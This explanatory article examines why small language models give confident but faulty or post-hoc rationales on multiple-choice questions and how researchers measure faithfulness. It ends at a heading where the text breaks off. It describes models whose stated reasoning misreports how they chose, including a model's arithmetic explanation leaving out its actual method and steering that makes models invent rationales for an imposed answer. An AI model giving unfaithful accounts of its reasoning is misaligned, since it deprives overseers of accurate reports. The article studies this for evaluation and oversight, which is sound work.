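# Why small language models give confident but unjustified reasoning on multiple-choice questions, and how to measure whether that reasoning is faithful

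## How a model answers a multiple-choice question and what makes a rationale faithful

A language model is a program that continues text, and developers often test language models with multiple-choice questions. In many of these tests, the model must write out its reasoning before it names an option. This reasoning is the rationale, also called a chain of thought or a reasoning trace. It reads like an explanation of the choice, but, especially with small models, it may contain false steps, fail to support the chosen option, or have had no influence on the choice.

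For example, *ReTraceQA* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025), a collection of annotated rationales from small models, includes a question about what may reduce ice buildup on a sidewalk. The options are (A) adding salt, (B) adding litter, (C) adding sand and (D) adding water. The model correctly states that salt lowers water's freezing point, but concludes that this "makes it easier for ice to form", so it rules out salt and picks sand.

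The claim about the freezing point is true, and it explains why people salt sidewalks, because salty water stays liquid at temperatures where plain water freezes. The model drew the opposite conclusion from it, in the same confident tone as the rest of the rationale. Anyone who knows about salt can catch that mistake, but it is much harder to find out whether the mistake is why the model picked sand.

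"Small" here means having at most about 10 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Molfese and colleagues use this cutoff, following earlier work, and study models with about 1 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Phi and Qwen families. The cutoff is a convention, and models just above it need not behave differently from those just below.

### From the question to the letter

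A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. If token $i$ has score $s_i$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

The software running the model then picks the most likely token or draws one at random according to the probabilities. It adds that token to the text and repeats the step. With random draws, the same question can produce a different rationale on each run.

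The prompt for a lettered question lists the options and ends with something like "The correct answer is:". *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) compares the probabilities of A, B, C and D at that point and counts the most likely letter as the model's answer. For example, if the scores for the sidewalk question were 3 for A (salt), 0 for B (litter), 2 for C (sand) and 0.5 for D (water), the probabilities would be 67%, 3%, 25% and 5%, ignoring the rest of the vocabulary, and the model's answer would be A.

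To answer with a letter, a model has to favour the right phrase and then connect it to the right symbol, a step that Wiegreffe and colleagues call symbol binding. It can manage the first step and fail at the second. It can also have a letter bias, which is a tendency to pick a certain letter whatever the option says. Another scoring method avoids letters by appending each option's text to the question separately and comparing the probabilities the model assigns them. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) describes both protocols and notes that the order of the options cannot matter under the second, because the model never sees them together. However, a phrase can then score well simply because it is common English, as Robinson and Wingate (2022) explain in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*.

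A model's direct answer is the letter it picks when the prompt tells it to answer without writing a rationale. For a question $q$, this is the letter $\ell$ with the highest $p(\ell \mid q)$. When the prompt asks for reasoning first, the model generates a rationale $r$ token by token and then scores the letters by $p(\ell \mid q, r)$, so its own text becomes part of its input. It does not go back to revise a sentence, although it can contradict it later. Once the model has written that salt helps ice form, that claim stays in its input at every later step.

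Suppose the claim lowers the score for A to 1 and raises the score for C to 3. Sand now has a probability of 79% and salt 11%, so the rationale has led the model to replace a correct direct answer with a wrong one. If the direct answer had already been sand, the final letter would be much weaker evidence of the claim's effect.

A rationale can influence the answer only if the model writes it before the letter. Even then it may not, because the question is still in the input when the model scores the letters. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) describes two paths that information can take from the prompt to the answer, one through the rationale and one direct. An ordinary model has both available, and nothing in the procedure above forces it to use the path through the rationale.

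### Sound, faithful, plausible, confident

A rationale is sound if its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) names two basic ways a rationale can be unsound. In confabulation, a premise is false but the conclusion follows; in non-entailment, the premises are true but the conclusion does not follow. A rationale can also have both faults. Some real outputs are hard to classify. The first version of ReTraceQA labelled the error in the sidewalk output a hallucination, meaning a false claim about the world. The later version uses the same salt inference to illustrate a reasoning error, meaning a correct fact followed by an invalid inference. Either label is defensible, because "Salt makes it easier for ice to form" does not follow from the sentence before it and is also a false premise for the sentence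 after it.

A rationale is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer, and plausible if people find it convincing. The distinction goes back to work on explaining earlier language systems. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that researchers repeatedly conflated the two. They give the example of a text generator, trained on explanations that people wrote, that supplies reasons for another model's decisions. Those reasons may be very convincing, but nothing ensures that they reflect how the other model made its decisions.

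Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that people cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness by reading it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. An explanation's usefulness is not evidence of its faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with the highlights than without them, even though the highlights don't explain how the system decided.

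The literature is inconsistent on whether a faithful rationale must also be sound. The 2025 version of *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, a position paper by Barez, Wu and colleagues, included correct procedure in its definition of faithfulness. In the November 2026 version, Barez and colleagues still list soundness beside causal relevance, causal dependence and completeness, but say it is not strictly required, since a model can itself reason wrongly. A few lines later they call all four criteria jointly necessary, which is hard to reconcile with that. The looser reading is better for small models. They reason badly fairly often, and someone trying to correct bad reasoning would want an accurate record of it, which the stricter definition would count as unfaithful.

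Confidence is a separate matter, and the word can refer either to a tone without hedges such as "perhaps" or to the probability the model gives its chosen letter, which is 79% for sand in the invented example. Calibration is how closely such probabilities match how often the model is right. A strong bias toward one letter can produce a very high probability with no reasoning behind it.

Soundness and faithfulness can combine in four ways, and the sidewalk question is enough to illustrate them all.

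| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound** | The model writes that salt lowers the freezing point and so melts ice, and it picks A because of that. | The model writes the same words, but it would have picked A whatever option A said. |
| **Unsound** | The model writes that salt helps ice form, rejects A for that reason and settles on sand. | The model writes the same words, but it had settled on sand before the first of them. |

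The text is identical across each row, so a reader who checks every step can tell which row a rationale belongs in, but not which column. The actual sidewalk output belongs in the bottom row, but the output alone doesn't show which column it belongs in. If it belongs in the right column, it is a post-hoc rationale, written for an answer the model had already chosen.

A rationale in the top right cell is the most likely to fool a careful reader because it has no error to find. Barez and colleagues describe an example from a larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. To add 36 and 59, the model partly used something like a lookup table for sums of numbers near those two. When a user asked how it had got the answer, its explanation was that it added digit by digit and carried the one. That method is valid, but the explanation leaves out part of what the model did. The model gave this explanation after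 its answer, but a rationale written before the answer can have the same fault.

Faithfulness also comes in degrees. An explanation is always simpler than the process it describes, so Jacovi and Goldberg expect that, for any explanation method, a determined critic can find an input on which it fails. They prefer to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for its purpose. On completeness, Barez and colleagues similarly hold that a rationale need only report the factors that mattered to the result, not every internal computation.

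### Getting at what the text does not show

One way to test whether an answer depends on its rationale is to delete the rationale, or reverse one of its steps, and see whether the chosen letter changes. The extent to which it changes is the answer's dependence on the rationale. Jia and colleagues call this property necessity and stress that it can't be determined from a transcript alone, because it concerns what would have happened with different text. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) makes the same point about chains whose steps are perfectly consistent with one another, which a model can produce either by working through them or as explanations after the fact.

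Dependence is necessary for faithfulness but does not guarantee it. Suppose the sidewalk prompt had included the remark "a professor thinks it's sand", and this remark led the model to write its bad sentence about salt. Cutting that sentence might well change the answer, but the rationale would still be unfaithful because it leaves out the remark that led to the sentence.

The other option is to look inside the model. It computes its scores through a stack of layers (28 in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that Wiegreffe and colleagues study). At every token, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. These encode what the model has computed from the text so far, but people can't interpret them just by reading them.

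A probe is a simple classifier that reads one piece of information from a model's activations. Cox and colleagues build theirs for yes-or-no questions. They record the activations at the last token before the rationale begins, group them by the answer the model went on to give, and average each group. They then subtract the "no" average from the "yes" average to get a direction. For a new question, the probe measures how far the activations point along that direction.

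With lists of only two numbers the arithmetic fits in a line. If the "yes" average is (3, 1) and the "no" average is (1, 2), the direction is (2, −1). New activations of (4, 1) give 4 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 7, which is positive, so the probe predicts yes; activations of (1, 3) give −1, and it predicts no. (The real probe also divides by the lengths of the two lists, which leaves the sign alone.)

If a probe like this does well on questions that were not used to build it, then the model's activations contained information about the final answer before the model wrote any reasoning. The model may not have used that information, so Cox and colleagues test this by adding the direction to the activations while the model writes and checking whether the answer changes.

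Both approaches measure a proxy for the reasoning process instead of observing it directly, and each proxy depends on its own assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that different tests of faithfulness can therefore give different results.

### Why multiple choice brings the problem out

Most multiple-choice tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. With four options, a blind guess therefore earns a quarter of a point on average, more than a blank does. Deducting a third of a point for each wrong answer would bring that average down to zero (¼ × 1 − ¾ × ⅓ = 0), but tests of language models rarely do this. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) compares models to students, who guess on multiple-choice exams and bluff on written ones when they are unsure. A multiple-choice question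 that requires a rationale can lead an unsure model to guess a letter and then bluff an argument for it.

The options themselves can also help reveal the answer. Someone can doubt that litter or water will clear an icy sidewalk without understanding how ice melts. *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber, 2025) discusses cruder shortcuts that let a model pick the right option without seeing the question. In the dataset HellaSwag, for instance, people wrote the correct answers and a model wrote the wrong ones, so a difference in style may be enough to identify the correct answer. A model that chooses by style will still write a rationale about the subject of the question, rather than "option B sounds more human", because the rationales in its training text discuss the subject.

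Balepur and colleagues draw on education research to argue that multiple-choice questions mostly test whether someone can recall, understand and apply knowledge, and that questions requiring real analysis are hard to write in this format. If a model can retrieve the fact directly, its answer depends little on the rationale, so the rationale can stop matching the answer without lowering the score. In *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024), Sprague and colleagues concluded that writing out reasoning helps mainly with mathematics and formal logic.

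More recent work complicates that for larger models trained to reason at length. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) argue in *Thinking to Recall* that these models recall simple facts better when they write first, partly because related facts in the rationale help them recall the right one. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) draws a similar conclusion about frontier models. The smallest model of stated size that Gekhman and colleagues use has 32 billion parameters, so it is uncertain how far these results apply to models under 10 billion. When a model invents one of the related facts in its rationale, its final answer is also more likely to be wrong.

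## How often small models reach the right answer with faulty reasoning

A false claim in a rationale makes a wrong answer more likely, but some rationales contain a false claim or an invalid step and still reach the right option. A test that checks only the chosen letter marks these answers fully correct. Finding out how common they are requires reading the rationales, as Molfese and colleagues did for ReTraceQA, which they presented at the ACL conference on computational linguistics in July 2026.

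### Expert readings of 2,421 rationales

Molfese and colleagues gave 3,334 questions to seven models: Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion, and Phi-4-mini. The questions came from four commonsense datasets: CommonsenseQA (five options), OpenBookQA (four), QASC (eight) and StrategyQA (yes or no). The models produced 23,338 rationales, and the researchers sampled one per question, mixing right and wrong answers and balancing the seven models. They then removed 358 cases, mostly because the question was ambiguous or the official answer was wrong, which left 2,421.

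Three of the researchers read these rationales alongside the correct answer and marked the first paragraph that contained an error. They ignored everything after it, because a step that follows from an earlier mistake is hard to call right or wrong. On 100 rationales that all three labelled independently, their Fleiss's kappa was 0.84, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

Each error got one of three labels: misinterpretation, hallucination or reasoning error. A misinterpretation is a misreading of the question, the options or the task. Asked what else hand dryers can do, one model wrote that it would choose option E, which did not exist, and then picked the listed option that seemed least likely to be correct. An example of a hallucination is one model's claim that bees get most of their nectar from leaves. This label also covers claims that nobody can verify. Another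 model made a reasoning error when it described ecru as a very light colour but concluded that ecru car seats would reflect little heat in a desert.

Hallucinations were the most common error in every dataset, from 41.9% of errors in CommonsenseQA to 62.5% in StrategyQA. Reasoning errors made up 27.9% to 35.4%, and misinterpretations 9.6% to 24.1%. These percentages cover all the flawed rationales, including those that ended in a wrong answer, so they could be different for right answers alone.

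Molfese and colleagues report that right answers came with faulty reasoning in 14.7% to 24.0% of cases, depending on the dataset, with an average of 17.9%. They describe this as a share of all instances in their abstract, but as a share of flawed rationales in their list of contributions. Their other numbers fit the abstract. In OpenBookQA, 184 of the 428 answers were wrong, and checking only the answer caught 74.3% of the flawed rationales. If every rationale with a wrong answer counts as flawed, as the annotation guidelines imply, there were about 248 flawed rationales, and about 64 of them ended in the right answer. That is 15% of all 428 rationales, close to the published 14.7%, but 26% of the flawed ones.

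To judge how likely a right answer's rationale is to be faulty, a reader needs a third denominator, the number of right answers. The resulting rate also doesn't depend on how many wrong answers the researchers chose to include. The last column below is calculated from the published figures.

| Dataset | Rationales | Right answers | Right but flawed, share of all rationales | Right but flawed, share of right answers |
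|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 899 | 603 | 16.3% | 24% |
| OpenBookQA | 428 | 244 | 14.7% | 26% |
| QASC | 464 | 245 | 16.6% | 31% |
| StrategyQA | 630 | 359 | 24.0% | 42% |

Across the whole collection, about 30% of right answers came with a flawed rationale. The high rate for StrategyQA is probably partly due to luck, since a model that reasons badly still has an even chance of getting a yes-or-no question right. Luck can't be the only cause, though, because QASC has a higher rate than OpenBookQA despite having twice as many options.

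The standard is also strict. The rationales average seven or eight steps, and a single error makes a rationale count as flawed, even if the error is in a passing remark about an implausible option. If each of eight steps had an independent 5% chance of containing an error, 34% of rationales would contain at least one (1 − 0.95⁸). "Flawed" rationales can therefore range from ones that argue against their own answers to mostly good ones with a single mistake.

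### Scores when the reasoning must be right too

Expert reading is slow, so Molfese and colleagues also used a judge model, a language model prompted to grade another model's output. They chose OpenAI's o1-mini and gave it the correct answers. They then ran the seven small models again on the four datasets and computed two scores. The first counted every correct choice, and the second counted a correct choice only if the judge also accepted the rationale.

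| Model | Right answer | Right answer and accepted rationale | Share of right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 49.0% | 23.4% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.9% | 36.9% | 39% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 70.2% | 50.8% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 70.4% | 48.5% | 31% |
| Phi-4-mini | 68.2% | 53.4% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.0% | 67.5% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.3% | 63.1% | 17% |

The drop averages 18.6 percentage points and shrinks as models grow. It falls from 25.6 points at 1 billion parameters to 13.2 at 8 billion in the Llama family, and from 24.0 to 13.5 in the Qwen family. The trend is steeper in the last column, again calculated from the published scores, because the smallest models have fewer right answers to begin with. On StrategyQA, Llama-3.2-1B was right 53.7% of the time, barely better than chance, and the judge accepted only 20.1% of its output.

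Part of the drop may come from the judge's own mistakes. When Molfese and colleagues tested o1-mini as a judge on rationales that experts had labelled, it rejected 15% to 23% of the valid ones, depending on the dataset. False alarms at that rate could account for the entire loss for the two largest models, which lost 17% of their right answers. But the rate evidently varies, since Llama-3.1-8B lost only 2.9 points on CommonsenseQA, under 4% of its right answers. Llama-3.2-1B lost half of its right answers, far too many for false alarms alone to explain.

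Molfese and colleagues provide some independent support for the direction of the trend. They broke down the expert labels by model and found that smaller models more often gave a right answer with a faulty rationale, although the models did not fall exactly in order of size in every dataset. Only about 350 of the labelled rationales came from each model, so small differences between models are unreliable.

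### How reliable model judges are

Molfese and colleagues tested eight language models as judges, and the results matter for every study that relies on a judge instead of a human reader. They measured two rates. One, $c$, is the share of valid rationales that the judge accepts. The other, $e$, is the share of flawed rationales in which it finds the exact paragraph of the first error. They combined the two in an F1 score,

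$$F_1 = \frac{2ce}{c+e},$$

which is low if either rate is low. With the correct answer in hand, o1-mini accepted 84.7% of the valid OpenBookQA rationales and located the error in 74.3% of the flawed ones, for an F1 of 79.2.

Averaged over the four datasets, o1-mini was the best judge both with the correct answer (F1 of 74.4) and without it (62.3). Much of the shortfall from a perfect score comes from having to find the exact flawed paragraph. When the judge only had to detect that a rationale was flawed, o1-mini with the correct answer caught 89.8% of flawed rationales, compared with 69.2% for a check of the answer alone. On CommonsenseQA, however, it did no better than the answer-only check, correctly classifying 81.9% of rationales as valid or flawed, compared with 82.2%.

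Weaker judges either reject too many valid rationales or accept too many flawed ones. Mistral-Small, with 24 billion parameters, rejected more than three quarters of the valid CommonsenseQA rationales even when given the correct answer. Process reward models, which are trained to score each step of a solution, accepted nearly everything. Molfese and colleagues tested five that were trained on mathematics. The five models' F1 scores averaged 21.1, and the best reached 40.7. One of them, Math-Shepherd, accepted 95.3% of valid CommonsenseQA rationales but found the error in only 4.2% of flawed ones, for an F1 of 8.

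All these judges date from early 2025 or before, and newer models may well do better. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026), a study of medical question answering, used a later model, Claude Sonnet 5, to decide whether a free-text answer matched the official one. An outside expert, a veterinarian, agreed with 49 of 50 verdicts. But comparing a short answer with a key is much easier than finding the first bad step in eight paragraphs, so this result is not evidence that newer models can judge reasoning equally well.

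### A much higher estimate

In *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons*, Advani (2026) found that 50% to 69% of correct answers, depending on the model, came with flawed reasoning. The study covers 10,734 rationales from Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. The models answered mathematical word problems (GSM8K), questions that require combining facts from several documents (HotpotQA) and multiple-choice science questions (ARC).

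Three judge models, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, scored every step as correct (1), partly flawed (0.5) or wrong (0), and Advani took the majority verdict. The average over the $n$ steps of a rationale is its Reasoning Integrity Score,

$$\text{RIS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i,$$

and Advani called a rationale flawed if its score fell below 0.8.

Differences between the tasks explain a little of the gap between this estimate and ReTraceQA's. On HotpotQA, the worst of the three tasks, 67.9% of correct answers were judged to have flawed reasoning. On ARC, the only multiple-choice task, the rate was 45.8% for Mistral, 47.0% for Llama and 61.4% for Qwen. These rates are still above the 24% to 42% in ReTraceQA, even though ReTraceQA included much smaller models, which should do worse.

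The 0.8 cut-off can raise or lower the figure. A four-step rationale with one wrong step scores 0.75 and counts as flawed. An eight-step rationale with one wrong step scores 0.875 and passes, though a ReTraceQA expert would have marked it as flawed. For long rationales, Advani's rule is therefore more lenient than ReTraceQA's and cannot explain why so many failed.

That leaves the judges as the most likely cause. GPT-4o-mini was also among the judges that Molfese and colleagues tested, and it rejected between 25% and 51% of valid rationales when it wasn't given the correct answer. A majority vote among three judges should remove some of those false alarms, but only if the other two don't share them. The remaining false alarms can greatly inflate the reported number of faulty rationales. Suppose 25 of 100 right answers have faulty rationales, and the judges catch 22 of those but also reject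 a third of the 75 sound ones. They would report 47 faulty rationales, nearly double the true number.

Advani reports a kappa of 0.657 on 500 steps, which is substantial agreement, but judges can agree with one another and still be wrong. Advani also trained a small classifier to predict the judges' verdicts from a numerical summary of the text and seven structural features, such as the number of steps and the length, and it reached an F1 of 0.86. This gives some reason to doubt the verdicts, because a network with about 300,000 parameters can hardly check facts or arithmetic. The verdicts must therefore correlate with features like topic, style and length. These may be signs of bad reasoning, or the judges may just be biased against them.

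Qwen2.5-7B appears in both studies, which allows a rough comparison. Advani's judges found fault with the reasoning behind 61% of its correct answers on ARC. On the four commonsense datasets, o1-mini, which was given the correct answer, rejected 17%. The difference in questions probably doesn't explain a gap this large. Advani suggests that Qwen scored worst of the three models because it writes longer rationales, which leave more room for error, but in ReTraceQA's comparison it was one of the two best.

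For multiple-choice questions, ReTraceQA deserves more weight because people read the rationales and the paper reports how well they agreed. Its estimate that about 30% of right answers come with faulty reasoning is an average over models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and the true rate is probably lower for the largest of them. Advani's figure is more useful as a warning about how much the result depends on who judges the reasoning.

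### Asking the model to check itself

Advani tried to improve the reasoning with two prompts that asked the model to review its own work. One told it to critique its previous reasoning and correct it if needed, and the other told it to verify each step before moving on. Both made the reasoning score worse in most cases. The average effect, measured as Cohen's d (the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores), was about −0.14 for self-critique and −0.15 for verification. These effects are small, and they depend on the same judges as the headline figure. If the judges are too harsh on everything, that affects a comparison between prompts less than it affects an absolute rate.

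Advani argues that models of this size produce "pseudo-reflection", text that looks like a review but doesn't check the reasoning. This explanation is plausible but untested. As evidence, Advani reports that after self-critique, calculation errors fell from 60.3% to 56.1% of all errors, while hallucinations and logical leaps each rose by about two percentage points. But these are shares of a total, so when one falls, the rest must rise overall. The increases therefore don't prove that the critique introduced new mistakes.

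Giving the models outside facts worked better on some tasks. When Advani supplied a passage with the relevant information, the reasoning score rose clearly on HotpotQA, moderately on the mathematics problems, and hardly at all on the multiple-choice science questions. These were ideal passages that were chosen with knowledge of the question, so an ordinary search system would help less.

### The same fluency at different sizes

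Faulty reasoning is a bigger problem when it looks sound, as in an example from Nananukul and Kejriwal. They gave the same medical exam question to a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters and to a larger Qwen model. Both wrote fluent, confident explanations of the same length and form, but the explanations differed on one anatomical fact that determined the answer. The smaller model's explanation was a confabulation as defined in the previous section, because its conclusion followed from a false premise.

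Nananukul and Kejriwal call this typical of their models' wrong answers, but they illustrate it with a single pair and give no count. It fits ReTraceQA, where false claims about the world were the most common type of error. A reader looking for gaps in the logic will miss these errors, because catching them takes knowledge of the subject, which the person asking may not have.

Their main experiment compared model sizes more broadly, testing a smaller and a larger model from each of six developers on 3,076 medical questions. Four of the six smaller models have under 10 billion parameters. On average, the larger model in each pair scored 8.7 percentage points higher. Scores varied more than that among the small models. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, Qwen 3.5 9B (released in March 2026) scored 91.9% and Llama 3.1 8B (2024) scored 67.5%. ReTraceQA and Advani's study both rely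 on models from the older generation, so the error rates they report may be too high for the best small models available now.

When Nananukul and Kejriwal removed the options and asked for a free answer, average accuracy over all twelve models fell from 82.3% to 50.9% on the three tests where this was possible. Blind guessing explains only part of the drop, since a model that knew 50.9% of the answers and guessed among four options on the rest would score about 63%. The rest of the drop presumably occurs because models can no longer recognize the right option or eliminate wrong ones, although a free answer is also easier to mark wrong. The accuracy gap between the larger and smaller models also widened, from 10.1 to 13.4 points. The options therefore seem to help small models more, and this help can lead a small model to pick the right letter and give an explanation it could not have produced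 without them.

### Breaking the rationale while the answer holds

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Answers, Fragile Logic*, tried to damage the reasoning. Their method, MATCHA, has two versions. The first inserts random tokens equal to about a fifth of the question's original length, then swaps some of them for tokens that change the rationale as much as possible and the answer as little as possible. The second leaves the text alone and slightly shifts the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token inside the model. A judge model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compares the rationales before and after the change.

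Jiang and colleagues ran this test on five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and counted how often the answer stayed right while the rationale became wrong. With inserted tokens, this happened on 3.7% of originally correct questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 13.7% for Llama-3-8B, averaged over three datasets. With shifted embeddings, the rates were erratic, ranging on StrategyQA from 2.1% for Zephyr-7B to 33.1% for a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1.

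The control condition makes these numbers less striking. On the mathematics problems, random tokens without any optimisation produced the effect in 10.0% of cases for Llama-3-8B, against 14.7% for the full method, so most of the effect comes from adding stray tokens rather than from optimising them. The added tokens can also change the meaning of the question. In one example, three children have 9, 5 and 2 balloons, and the inserted tokens create what looks like a fourth owner. The model gave the original answer, 16, then counted an extra two balloons and arrived at 18, which is defensible given how the garbled question reads.

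A bigger limitation is that the models gave the answer before the explanation, an order Jiang and colleagues chose so that they could disturb the explanation separately. A rationale that comes after the answer cannot influence it. The experiment shows that a small model can give a right answer and then explain it badly, but the separation between the two is part of the design. That separation could be much weaker when the rationale comes first, as it does in ReTraceQA.

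### Why an unsound rationale may still be faithful

Experts and judge models label whether a rationale is sound, not whether it is faithful. In ReTraceQA, one rationale for a question about where people throw a ball at pins includes the false claim that a bowling alley is not the typical place. If the model had still picked the bowling alley, it might have chosen that answer from the start and never used the claim, or it might have relied on the claim along with other mistakes that happened to lead to the right answer. An annotator would give the rationale the same label in either case.

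The models' answers may draw on something besides the faulty steps. In QASC, about 77 of the 296 flawed rationales (26%) ended in the right answer, compared with 12.5% for blind guesses among eight options. Because the sample contains a lower proportion of right answers than the models normally give, the rate in their normal output is probably higher. But the stated reasoning could still have led to the right answer if the error concerned an option that played no part in the choice, or if sound steps ruled out some options before the faulty one.

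A rationale can be free of errors and still not reflect how the model chose its answer. In ReTraceQA, experts found no error in the rationales for roughly 70% of the right answers, but any number of those rationales could be justifications for a choice the model had already made. Checking this requires knowing which option the model would have picked before it began writing.

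## Answers settled before the rationale is written

The answer a model gives without a rationale is a first indication of which option it favoured before writing. But getting the same answer after a rationale doesn't show that the answer was already settled, because the rationale may have led the model to it independently. Several groups of researchers have therefore looked for the answer in the model's activations before it writes the first word of the rationale.

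They propose roughly this process. As the model reads the question and the options, its activations come to favour one option, and this leaning lasts until the end of the prompt. The model then computes each token of the rationale from the activations of everything before it, so the leaning can affect which facts the rationale mentions, how it describes them and which option it names at the end. The model doesn't need to plan a misleading argument. If it leans toward sand, sentences that favour sand only have to become a little more likely at each step.

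When a model settles on an answer before writing its rationale, the rationale is post-hoc but not necessarily unfaithful, as *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) points out. For example, a model may choose salt immediately because salt melts ice, and then give that as its reason.

### How the leaning forms

In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) studied two small models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B, as they read four-option science questions and answered directly. At the line break after each option, a probe could often distinguish the option the model would choose from the others. After the last option, another probe could identify the chosen option's position in the list.

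To test whether this signal represented the option or its letter, Wong and colleagues shuffled the letters but left the options in place, so the third option might be labeled A. Just after the options, the probe still detected the winning position but not the winning letter. It could detect the letter only later, in the text that prompts for the answer. The models seem to choose an option first and then match it to its letter, which is the symbol binding that Wiegreffe and colleagues described.

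Wong and colleagues then tested whether the models use these signals by taking the part of the activations that a probe reads in one run and copying it into another run with altered options or letters. Copying the winner signal at the end of the options had almost no effect on the letter, but copying it at the last token before the letter had a large effect. The signals at the individual options had more influence. Copying these signals with options matched by letter restored 75% to 87% of the original letter's lead in Llama and 38% to 45% in Qwen.

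*Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs on multiple-choice question answering tasks* (ICML 2026) extends this to models that do write a rationale. In three model families, it found a "correctness direction" in the activations at the last few tokens of each option and the separator after it. Pushing the activations along this direction made the models invent a rationale for whichever option the researchers had chosen.

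"Correctness" here means what the model treats as correct. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) distinguishes a model's commitment to an answer from evidence that the answer is true, because a model can also commit to a wrong answer.

However, a signal at each option can't be the whole mechanism. *Correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice* points out that a model can't rate the options as it reads them if the question comes last. It also can't determine whether "rock" wins a game of rock-paper-scissors before it has read the other option. Yet on some tasks, Llama models scored above 90% whether the question came before or after the options, and they relied on nearly the same attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) in both cases. This objection concerns how the leaning forms, but a model that reads the question last can still settle on an option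 before it writes a rationale.

### Reading the answer before the first word

Cox and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence that small models do this. They tested Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion on four two-option tasks. The models had to decide whether a sentence contains an anachronism (such as an iPhone at the battle of Iwo Jima), whether a conclusion follows from some premises, whether an action is socially acceptable, and whether a sentence about sports is plausible. Each prompt included four worked examples with reasoning, and the researchers randomly assigned "yes" and "no" to the letters A and B.

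In symbols, with $\mathbf{x}$ for the activations at the last token of the prompt and $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ for their average over the questions with each final answer, the probe described earlier is

$$\mathbf{w} = \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{yes}} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{no}}, \qquad s = \frac{\mathbf{x} \cdot \mathbf{w}}{\lVert \mathbf{x} \rVert \, \lVert \mathbf{w} \rVert}.$$

In the earlier two-number example, a direction of (2, −1) and new activations of (4, 1) give a score $s$ of 7/√85, or about 0.76. Cox and colleagues built each probe from 500 questions and tested it on another 500. They grouped the questions by the answer's meaning, not its letter, so letter bias can't explain the result.

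They measured success by AUC (area under the ROC curve), which is the chance that a random question the model will answer "yes" gets a higher score than a random question it will answer "no". Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For example, if two "yes" questions score 0.8 and 0.3 and two "no" questions score 0.5 and 0.1, the "yes" question scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75.

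The table shows the range over the five models, except in the accuracy column, which shows an average calculated from the published scores. The last two columns come from experiments described later.

| Task | Probe AUC | Change in accuracy with a rationale | Answers flipped by removing the rationale | Answers flipped by a wrong rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.988–1.000 | +1.2 points | 2–14% | 52–78% |
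| Logical deduction | 0.688–0.878 | +9.7 points | 0–20% | 18–40% |
| Social acceptability | 0.993–0.998 | −0.2 points | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sports plausibility | 0.808–0.961 | +9.4 points | 10–52% | 16–54% |

The AUC is above 0.9 for 14 of the 20 combinations of model and task. The exceptions are all five models on logical deduction and the smallest Qwen model on sports. Cox and colleagues say the results on logical deduction are weak because the rationale is useful there, and a model that works out its answer while writing has no answer to detect beforehand.

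That explanation fits only part of the data. Rationales helped almost as much on sports, where the probes mostly did well. Within logical deduction, Gemma 2 9B gained the most from its rationales (24.2 points), even though its early answers were the easiest for the probes to read. Gemma 2 2B gained nothing, and its early answers were the hardest to read. It was right only 62% of the time on a two-option task, so many of its answers may have been close to random and therefore impossible for any probe to predict.

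One objection is that the probe may detect what a question is about instead of a commitment to an answer. For example, if a model called every sentence about phones an anachronism, a probe that only detected phones would predict its answers well. Cox and colleagues reply that the probes detect general concepts such as "implausible" or "anachronistic", and that they don't expect to find a feature that means "my answer is A". They argue that a general concept can reasonably be called the model's early answer if its activation on a question determines the result. When they translated the probe directions into vocabulary, the top words included "impossible" for anachronisms and "inappropriate" for social acceptability, but many others were meaningless fragments.

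Under this reply, the probe may still be detecting the model's assessment of the question, including its mistakes, rather than a decision. Qwen 2.5 1.5B got about a third of the anachronism questions wrong when it wrote a rationale, yet the probe predicted its answers with an AUC of 0.988. A probe that detected only which answer was correct would have done much worse.

### Pushing the answer along the probe's direction

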